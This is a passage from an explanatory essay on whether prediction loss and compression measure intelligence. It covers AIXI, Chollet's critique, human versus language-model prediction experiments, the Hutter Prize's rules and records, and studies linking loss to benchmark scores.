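*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that Solomonoff's result does not satisfactorily limit the number of wrong guesses, and derives limits that do. For a sequence that a program p generates without randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the total number of errors to about 1.4 times ℓ(p), the length of p. A predictor that always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability makes at most ℓ(p) errors, because each wrong guess means that M gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2 and so lost at least one bit, and M can lose only ℓ(p) bits in total.

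These theorems are the strongest support for the argument. If some program could describe how people produce text, M would eventually predict that text almost as well as a predictor that started with the program.

However, no program can compute M or K. Mahoney gives the standard proof for K. If a program could compute K, a program shorter than 10,000 bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But a string printed by a program that short has a complexity below 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

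Nobody can tell how much a text could still be compressed. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". A short program can produce the encrypted data, which looks random to anyone without the key. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers, Hutter suggests that if the universe is computable from simple initial conditions, a program of perhaps a few kilobytes could simulate it, find a billion bytes of Wikipedia inside the simulation and print them. So the shortest description of a text may have little to do with understanding it as a reader does.

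Mahoney replies that compressing text is "only as hard as AI", and that the human brain suggests it can be done. That is reasonable, but it makes human performance the target instead of the uncomputable ideal, so it matters how well people predict text.

### AIXI, a predictor with a planner

Predicting well is not the same as acting well. In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to an agent called AIXI, which takes actions (a), receives observations (o) and rewards (r), and tries to collect as much reward as possible by step m. At step k it chooses

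aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the round brackets after "max" and Σ show what each ranges over. The last sum is the predictor. It covers every program q that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards, including all those received so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* describes it as Solomonoff's distribution with actions added. Everything to its left is the planner, which goes through all possible futures up to step m, averages over what might happen after each action, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

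Hutter and Shane Legg turned this into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is its expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "the big crux". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a "mathematical 'solution'" to the problem of AI and says it is more a theory or definition than an algorithm.

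Mahoney cites this work as proof that finding the best behaviour is equivalent to compressing one's observations, but the formula supports a weaker claim because compression supplies only the predictor. An agent that could foresee the consequences of every chess move but moved at random would still lose. AIXI's planner can be simple because it searches every possible future. No real machine can do that, so a real agent needs intelligence to plan as well as to predict.

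Acting also makes a bad starting assumption more dangerous. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, choosing a different universal computer changes the error bound for prediction only by a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad assumption because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If it starts out assuming that a certain action leads to disaster, it may never try that action and never learn that the assumption was wrong. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of computer for this sort of reason.

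*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a similar worry about language models, noting that a model could predict tokens better than people and still plan poorly. Researchers measure loss by having the model predict each token from the correct text so far, but when it carries out a task, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

A defender can answer that text also records plans and decisions, so a good predictor can estimate what a skilled person would do next. This works when the text contains enough examples of skilled people making similar choices. Otherwise, something has to turn predictions into good actions. Pachocki allows for this when he describes most of today's other methods as ways of harnessing a trained predictor.

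### Does a low loss show an ability to learn?

A model can reach a low loss by learning quickly or by learning from an enormous amount of text. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that only the first is a sign of intelligence. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In outline, each task contributes

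skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the score, which is an average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values them. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution in the test differs from the simplest solution that worked in training. Chollet defines all three using Kolmogorov complexity, so the disagreement with Hutter is not about whether to measure intelligence with codelengths, but about which codelengths matter.

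Suppose two hypothetical models start with equal priors and reach the same loss on the same held-out text. One learned from a gigabyte of text, about as much language as Mahoney estimates a person processes in a lifetime, and the other learned from 10,000 gigabytes. The first model is likely to be much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

Chollet also argues that compressing the past can leave a system badly prepared for the future. Suppose a program learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if the number is above zero" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

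This proves less than it seems to. If the correct label for −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Solomonoff's predictor would also keep the longer program, because it keeps every program that fits the data and only gives the longer ones less weight.

The objection that a model can gain skill simply from more training data is harder to answer, because developers publish a model's loss after training, however much text it needed. A prequential code accounts for the amount of text, because it is shorter for a model that learns faster. Hutter recommends this kind of measurement for large networks in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ, partly because it penalises programs that memorise without generalising. But it measures only how fast a model learns to predict the corpus, while Chollet wants to know how fast it would learn something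 its developers had not prepared it for.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and others question it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for efficient learning, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

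### How well do people predict text?

People understand text but cannot compress it efficiently. According to Mahoney, this is because the encoder and decoder must use exactly the same probabilities. Two people never agree exactly, and one person's expectations change from day to day. People can easily tell that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", but they can't reliably assign a probability to either. Researchers have therefore had to estimate people's predictive loss indirectly.

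In 1951, Shannon asked people to guess an English text one character at a time. The text used only 26 letters and the space, so guessing with equal probabilities would have required 4.75 bits per character. From the guesses, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because many different sets of probabilities would lead people to make the same guesses.

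In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next character instead. With 27 possible characters and fair odds, a player who stakes a fraction p of their money on the right one ends up with 27p times as much, so the growth of the money reveals the player's probabilities. Cover and King concluded that the entropy of Shannon's material was at most 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney thinks this is too high, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. Mahoney simulated Shannon's game with known models and estimates about 1 bit, plus about 0.25 bits for punctuation and capital letters.

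Qwen3-14B needed only 0.60 bits per byte on Greene's news articles, which included punctuation and capitals. The texts differ too much for an exact comparison, but a direct contest between people and much weaker models gave a similar result.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

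Accuracy counts only the top guess, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Asking people for probabilities for 50,000 tokens would be impractical, so 54 participants instead saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They chose one of eleven percentages for how likely each was to be right. Shlegeris and colleagues used the ratios between these probabilities to estimate how much probability people gave the real token. People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters.

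The comparison was not entirely fair to people, who are not used to predicting tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably. The second experiment gives only a rough estimate of human perplexity, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand and people are bad at giving well-calibrated probabilities in any case. The first experiment avoided these problems by asking people only to name the most likely token, and they still did worse.

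Hutter writes in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers that a program which compresses Wikipedia better than a human will predict better, "and hence should be smarter". This is hard to reconcile with GPT-2 small, which predicted web text better than people did, even though, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, people write more coherent text than GPT-2. Few would find a definition of intelligence useful if it ranked GPT-2 small above those people.

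Shlegeris and colleagues explain the result by the difference between predicting and writing. Coherent writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while good prediction requires probabilities for all the plausible ones, which depend on many details that don't affect coherence. Predicting web pages can also require very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests that the models may have done better because they store more general knowledge.

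The argument from ideal prediction implies that a predictor with no excess loss would have to match human reasoning wherever the text depends on it, but it does not rank two predictors that both fall short. A model can have a lower total loss than a person even if it predicts worse where the text depends on reasoning. Suppose two tokens in a 100-token passage depend on reasoning. If a person's loss is 3 bits lower than the model's on each of those two, and the model's loss is half a bit lower on each of the other 98, the model's total loss is 43 bits lower.

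## What did the Hutter Prize set out to measure, and what have its results shown?

In August 2006, Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, based on the idea that better compression requires more intelligence. It pays anyone who can compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the previous winner. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives as the motive that intelligence is "a slippery concept" while file sizes are "hard numbers".

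The sample was originally enwik8, a 100-megabyte file. In 2020, Hutter replaced it with enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006, and raised the prize fund from 50,000 to 500,000 euros.

### The rules and the reasons for them

An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, which is a program that recreates the file when someone runs it. The score, S, is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive. If L is the previous record, the award is

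500,000 euros × (L − S) ÷ L

and S must be at least 1% below L. Under the Hutter Prize rules, the programs can use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, no graphics processor (GPU), and no outside files or network. They must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. One of the organisers' test machines, a laptop, scores about 1,427 on one core, which allows 49 hours.

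The archive has to restore the file exactly, including spelling mistakes that a human reader would ignore. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter argues that these mistakes matter little because enwik9 contains few of them and they add about the same amount to every contestant's archive. Some mistakes also follow a pattern. A writer who types "y" for "z" may have a German keyboard, and a program that linked this mistake to the subject of the article would save bits.

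The prize counts the size of the program as well as the archive, which blocks memorisation because moving a sentence from the archive into the program saves nothing. A word list is worth including only if it shortens the archive by more than its own length. In August 2006, Alexander Rhatushnyak entered paq8hp1, which included a dictionary tuned to enwik8. The program was 171,436 bytes larger than the baseline program, but its archive was 722,790 bytes smaller, partly because of other improvements.

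The enwik8 contest counted only the sizes of the archive and the decompressor. Hutter now counts the compressor too, because otherwise an entrant could do all the learning in advance, by hand or on enormous computers, and submit only the result. A hand-made word table now adds two or three times as much to the total size, since both programs need a copy. This encourages entrants to write a short program that extracts the table from enwik9.

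AI developers usually guard against memorisation by testing on held-out text. Hutter distrusts this method because the held-out text may closely resemble the training data or may leak, and a huge network trained on the whole internet may already have seen it. The Hutter Prize instead includes the size of the entrants' programs in the score. This guards against memorisation even when entrants have read the whole test text, so the organisers can publish that text, enwik9.

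The limits on time and memory are meant to reward ideas rather than spending. With unlimited computing, an entrant could in principle run every short program until one printed the file. The limits also keep the contest open to people with ordinary computers. Rhatushnyak, who won all four awards for enwik8, used to cycle 8 kilometres to a friend's house to test programs. Hutter excludes GPUs because they favour methods that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and a good idea may not work that way.

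### Twenty years of records

| File | Date | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | March 2006 | paq8f (baseline) | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| | September 2006 | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
| | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| | May 2009 | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| | November 2017 | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
| enwik9 | July 2019 | phda9 v1.8 (baseline) | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
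| | May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| | July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| | February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| | September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |
| | June 2026 | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 0.877 |
| | 19 July 2026 | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 0.868 |
| | 24 July 2026 | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 0.803 |

The fall from 1.22 to 0.93 bits per byte between the two files reflects the larger size of the second file rather than better programs. These programs learn as they compress, and enwik9 gives them ten times as much text to learn from as enwik8. The same program, phda9 v1.8, needs 1.20 bits per byte on enwik8 and 0.93 on enwik9, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

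Most of the enwik9 winners only just reached the 1% threshold, and cmix-lex exceeded it by 13,558 bytes. Four weeks later, fx2-cmix-T reduced the record by 7.5%, the largest improvement in the prize's history, and earned 37,300 euros. Hutter had expected improvements of at most about 1% a year for the next twenty years.

Hutter takes Shannon's lowest estimate for English, 0.6 bits per character, to mean that people might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 megabytes. The current record is a third larger. The comparison is rough because a quarter of the file is not ordinary prose.

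### What the winning programs do

The winners build on PAQ, a series of compressors that Mahoney started in the early 2000s. PAQ uses a method called context mixing. The program predicts the file one bit at a time, and many small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is 1. Each model looks at a different context, such as the last three characters, or the current word and the one before it. A small neural network called a mixer combines their estimates:

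P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢxᵢ)), with xᵢ = ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the probability from model i, and wᵢ is that model's current weight in the mixer. If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and have weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.87. If the next bit is 1, the mixer raises both weights, the first by about five times as much because that model's probability was further from 0.5. The decompressor makes the same adjustments, as in Alice's prequential code, so the archive does not need to contain the weights.

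Rhatushnyak's early entries also replaced common words with short codes before compressing the text. The 80 most frequent words got one-byte codes, another 2,560 got two-byte codes, and 40,960 got three-byte codes. In paq8hp3, Rhatushnyak rearranged the dictionary so that words with related meanings or the same ending had neighbouring codes. The models could then learn which kinds of word tend to follow one another. Its archive was 149,180 bytes (0.9%) smaller than the previous version's.

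Later winners reordered the articles. starlit puts similar articles next to each other, so that the models have recently processed the names and phrases that come up next. *fx2 cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) took its order from an outside language model, which turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content. Orav and Knoll had to submit only a program that used the resulting order, not the language model itself.

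Under a time limit, making a program faster can also improve its compression. Fifteen optimisations made *cmix-obias* 76% faster, and the time saved was used to run a larger neural network. The entry also contains a small network of 23,002 bytes, trained in advance to correct the predictions.

### Understanding English or fitting one file

In a January talk, *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asked whether the winning programs learn syntax, semantics or "just formatting", and said that nobody knows. Fraser pointed out that winners often exploit Wikipedia's markup and conventions, and suspects that the recent ones are overfitted to enwik9. The rules allow overfitting, so a program can win even if it is useless on every other file.

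Some of the gains clearly do not come from a program's understanding. The order of the articles in enwik9 does not help with any other text. Rhatushnyak's word groups contain knowledge of English, but he supplied it and the program only used it.

Other gains are more general. Soon after paq8hp5 won, another programmer put its model improvements into paq8j, a general-purpose compressor with no dictionary. The mixers also have to learn mostly from the text. Hutter admits that entrants tune their programs to enwik9 but expects the major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language for themselves. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the improvement is general and how much is specific to enwik9. Running the winners on a different gigabyte of Wikipedia would help separate the two, because the savings from fitting enwik9 would disappear.

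Fraser also doubts that the contest rewards deep understanding, since the extra code would take up more space than it saved. If 10,000 bytes of code let a program identify the murderer in detective stories like the earlier one, saving 3 bits each time, the code would have to solve almost 27,000 mysteries in enwik9 to offset its own size. A rule about how Wikipedia formats its links is much shorter and applies on almost every page.

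The objection is weaker against a program that learns, because its code does not grow with each thing it learns. Hutter hopes that a winning algorithm, given a thousand times the resources, would excel at some other AI task. Success at such a task would be better evidence for the prize's premise than cutting another megabyte from the record compressed size.

### The same file without the hardware limits

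Mahoney's benchmark ranks compressors on enwik9 without the prize's hardware limits and offers no money. It counts the archive and the decompressor but not the compressor, so fx2-cmix scores slightly lower there than in the prize. These were the top three in March 2026.

| Program | Method | Total size (bytes) | Memory | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 7.6 GB | 67 hours |
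| cmix v21 | Context mixing | 108,244,767 | 31 GB | 173 hours |
| fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 110,351,665 | 8.8 GB | 76 hours |

The leader, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), was only 2.8% ahead of the best prize-winner. Four months later, fx2-cmix-T beat the Transformer by more than 6% while staying within the prize's limits.

Fabrice Bellard reported in *NNCP v2* (2021) that an earlier version of nncp was the first practical Transformer to beat the best conventional programs on enwik9. It ran on a desktop computer with one GPU. On the smaller enwik8, where a large network's early mistakes count for more, it did slightly worse than cmix, at 1.20 bits per byte against 1.19.

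A newer Transformer, tufazip, reduces the number of bytes that those early mistakes add. It compresses enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per byte, and came second on Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026, presumably behind fx2-cmix-T. Its network has 163 million parameters (He, *tufazip*, 2026), which at two bytes each would take up 326 megabytes, about three times the program's entire score.

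Tommy He avoided most of this added size by submitting only a starting point. He trained a smaller network of 34 million parameters and compressed it to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. Tufazip copies this network's two layers to make twelve, which continue learning separately as the program works through the file. The decompressor repeats this learning, so the submission doesn't need to include the 163 million parameters.

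The design combines a two-part code with a prequential code. The starting network adds 0.035 bits per byte to the score, so it is worth including only if it lowers the predictive loss by more than that.

Ordinary language models, which finish learning before they compress anything, do far worse when their own size counts toward the compressed total. *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling* reports a new best result for such models on enwik9, at around 18% of the original size, but about fifty programs on Mahoney's list do better.

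### Does the size rule exclude modern AI?

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the essayist Gwern (2026) admires the size rule as a defence against memorisation but argues that it has made the contest "practically irrelevant". The rule excludes the best AI systems, which are now huge models trained on vast amounts of text.

Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model must compress 800 terabytes of text before its savings equal its extra size. On enwik9 it would save just 1.25 megabytes, which would be enough to win a prize if the model's size were not counted.

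The record for enwik9 is now about 100 megabytes, including the decompression program, so a program larger than that cannot win even if it predicts every byte perfectly. Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of the models that Greene tested, would take up about 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter.

Hutter already replies to part of this criticism in his FAQ. A large network can enter if it learns during compression, as nncp and tufazip do. This doesn't help today's leading models, because their abilities come from far more than a gigabyte of text, and Hutter concedes that large Transformers are too slow for the contest's time limit. He also suggests using larger corpora, which would make model size matter less, but Gwern calculates that a terabyte model would need a corpus hundreds of thousands of times larger than enwik9.

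Gwern also says that in twenty years the prize has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI", apart from giving other researchers two convenient test files. The record set in July 2026 shows that the contest can still produce large improvements, but not that it has influenced mainstream AI.

In Gwern's proposed replacement, entrants could train models of any size on any existing text. The organisers would then freeze the entries and test them on later edits to Wikipedia, so nobody could memorise the answers in advance. Every entry would have the same limit on the computing used for its predictions.

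Each entrant would also see the current champion's predictions and could copy them. The score would count only the entrant's improvement on those predictions. If the champion gave the next token a probability of 1/4, an entrant that gave it 1/2 would gain one bit, and one that gave it 1/8 would lose one bit. Gwern wants to stop competitors from spending most of their effort relearning what the champion can already predict.

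Testing on future text removes Hutter's worry about leaks, though new text may still repeat old text. Hutter's objection that a rich company could buy an advantage is stronger, because Gwern would limit the computing power used for predictions but not for training. Gwern replies that a bigger model would earn nothing by matching the champion's answers and would have to find the champion's mistakes, but more training is one of the surest ways to find them.

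Gwern's contest would test what a model already knows, while Hutter's tests how much a program can learn from one gigabyte, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in 2026, borrowed from both approaches. According to *Parameter Golf Live AI Commentary*, a guide for entrants, the model had to fit into 16 megabytes and train in under ten minutes on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. The score was the model's loss in bits per byte on held-out web text. Size did not count toward the score, so entrants gained nothing by going below 16 megabytes.

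*Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, reports that the best score fell 14% in six weeks, from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte, with no change to the hardware or the data. The enwik9 record took seven years to fall by the same percentage, but those improvements started from a program Rhatushnyak had been refining for more than a decade.

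## How closely does loss track scores on other tasks?

The Hutter Prize tests entries only on compression, so its results cannot show whether better compressors are also better at other tasks. Researchers can easily check this with language models by measuring a model's loss on a text and then giving the same model exam questions or programming problems.

### Thirty-one models on a straight line

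Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared compression with benchmark scores across 31 public base models with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models such as Llama and Qwen, nine specialised in code, and three specialised in mathematics. The researchers chose models with different training data, tokenisers and architectures. They picked a corpus and a set of benchmarks for each of three areas.

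| Area | Corpus | Benchmarks | Correlation of loss with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code from GitHub, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, the mathematics part of MMLU | −0.953 |

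A correlation of −1 would mean the models lay exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With all three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Rewording the prompts can move a score by about 2 points, so the line fits about as well as anyone could expect.

Huang and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, which for English text is nearly the same as bits per byte. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, so that models with longer context windows had no advantage. Across three different samples of web pages, a model's loss typically varied by only 0.002 bits per character, which corresponds to about a quarter of a point of benchmark score on their line.

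The researchers used the newest text they could get for the corpora, from June to October 2023, so that the models would not have trained on it. This protection was incomplete because several of the models came out in 2024. The researchers also checked whether each model had trained on the benchmarks by looking at the 20% of tokens in a question to which it gave the lowest probability. If even those probabilities were high, the model had probably trained on the question. The three Qwen models showed signs of this on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and scored higher than their loss predicted. The researchers left them out of the mathematics correlation because of the signs of training.

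How closely loss tracked scores depended on the corpus used to measure it. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with loss was −0.890 on web pages but −0.930 on textbooks. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers paired mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked scores more closely than loss on either alone.

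Huang and colleagues call the straight line "a universal principle", a claim that goes well beyond their evidence from 31 models of one period. They also left out models too weak to do the tasks, because those models' scores were mostly noise, so the line covers only models that had already begun to succeed.

### A curve for code

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear relationship. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. Some base models could solve a problem but returned an empty answer or a placeholder such as "TODO", while others had trained on exam-style questions that raised their scores.

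The researchers therefore briefly trained every model on 4,995 extra examples, chosen to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge. On one benchmark, this reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks, which covered several programming languages and involved writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They measured loss on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024.

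After the extra training, the relationship was strong again, but curved. The logarithm of the score fell in a straight line as loss rose, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal reduction in loss multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points.

The difference is easy to miss within the range of the data but becomes large outside it. In this invented example, both rules fit the same two models, one scoring 20% at 0.40 bits per character and the other scoring 40% at 0.30.

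| Bits per character | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a straight line | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Score on a logarithmic curve | 10% | 20% | 28% | 40% | 80% |

At 0.35 the two predictions differ by less than 2 points, which is within the noise of most benchmarks, but at 0.20 they differ by 20 points. The logarithmic rule also fails at low enough values, since at 0.15 it would predict a score of 113%. Any rule for a score capped at 100% has to flatten out somewhere, and results from the models tested so far may not show where.

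Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only one end of the curve, which looks almost straight. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line. One error is probably in logarithms and the other in ordinary scores, which would make this evidence weaker than it looks.

The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average. Code-repair scores varied widely at a given loss, and the relationship was much weaker for the database language SQL than for Python. On McEval, a test covering many programming languages, OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter model solely because of its results in C and C++.

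### Holding the training data fixed

The models in both studies differed in many ways at once, so neither study can show which differences matter. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), some from public models and others from models of around 400 million parameters that they trained themselves.

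They compared each model's loss on broad text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the two were related by

answer loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and the researchers fitted K and κ to the results. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could see or the settings of the training algorithm moved models along this curve but not off it. Changing the tokeniser usually made little difference. Even replacing a Transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries forward a running summary of the text, had only a slight effect.

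Changing the training data shifted the whole curve. The researchers trained Llama (a Transformer) and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters, each on roughly 8 billion tokens from one of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (more general web pages), and part of The Pile (a mixture that includes papers and code).

| Training data | Model | Average loss on five broad corpora | Average loss on correct answers to five benchmarks |
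|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on broad text, but their losses on benchmark answers differed by 0.74. The models trained on The Pile predicted broad text best, but the FineWeb-Edu models predicted the answers better. When Llama and Mamba models were trained on the same data, the largest gap in their losses on the answers was 0.16, and in that case the model with the slightly higher text loss did better on the answers.

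Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this regularity the perplexity–capability correspondence, where models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss. Their method for comparing architectures depends on it. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million each, so if loss is a reliable guide, researchers can try hundreds of small models instead of one large one.

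Lourie and colleagues mostly assume that loss corresponds to task scores, but they checked this on two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place a normalisation step. On several benchmarks, including an easy set of school science questions, both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. The check was limited because the models were tiny and the researchers had to choose tasks on which such models could score above chance. They warn that changing the data breaks the correspondence.

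Some changes to the training data seem to leave the relationship between loss and benchmark accuracy intact. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. The average benchmark accuracies of all the resulting models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss in bits per byte.

The correspondence may also fail after further training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, made no difference to the curve, but they tried only two values and did not train the models further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested models after fine-tuning them on reasoning tasks. In three of its five groups of models, some models with lower pretraining loss scored worse.

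This evidence supports using loss to compare models within one family, where the developer keeps the training data much the same. It gives less support to Pachocki's proposal to compare developers, who train on different data.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Averaging over many benchmarks hides how differently individual tasks behave. In a 2024 study, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of various sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results task by task and found that only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to relate score to loss.

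On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others showed no trend, or one obscured by noise. On another group, scores stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply.

Loss can still be informative about the remaining 61% of tasks. If scores on a task rise steeply at a certain loss, they depend on loss, even though nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve. Some irregularities also came from how researchers ran the tests. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave an irregular result in Gadre's study but a clean curve in another study with a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

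The corpus used to measure loss can change which model looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another web-based collection, RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to do so when it was measured on program code.

Benchmark scores themselves also fluctuate during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but kept jumping up and down from one checkpoint to the next. The models' answers to many questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, even late in training.

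During the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, its scores on multiple-choice questions averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Its average score across all task types had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Larger models' scores were not reliably steadier. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the variation and usually raised scores a little.

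This noise limits how well anything can predict a model's score on a single benchmark. If stopping training slightly earlier would have changed the score by 3 points, no measure of the model's general ability could predict that score to within a point.

### Loss on the correct answers

Developers often avoid the noise by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting how often it answers correctly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this measure task loss in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. In one of their questions, from the HellaSwag benchmark, the model reads a description of a woman trying to bath a dog and must predict what happens next. The correct ending is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." The task loss is the model's loss in bits per byte on this ending alone, given the description.

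Accuracy discards much of the information in a model's probabilities. If a model raises the probability of the correct ending from one in a million to one in a thousand but still gives a wrong ending a higher probability, its accuracy on the question stays at zero, while its task loss falls considerably. Task loss therefore shows progress in small models whose accuracy is no better than chance.

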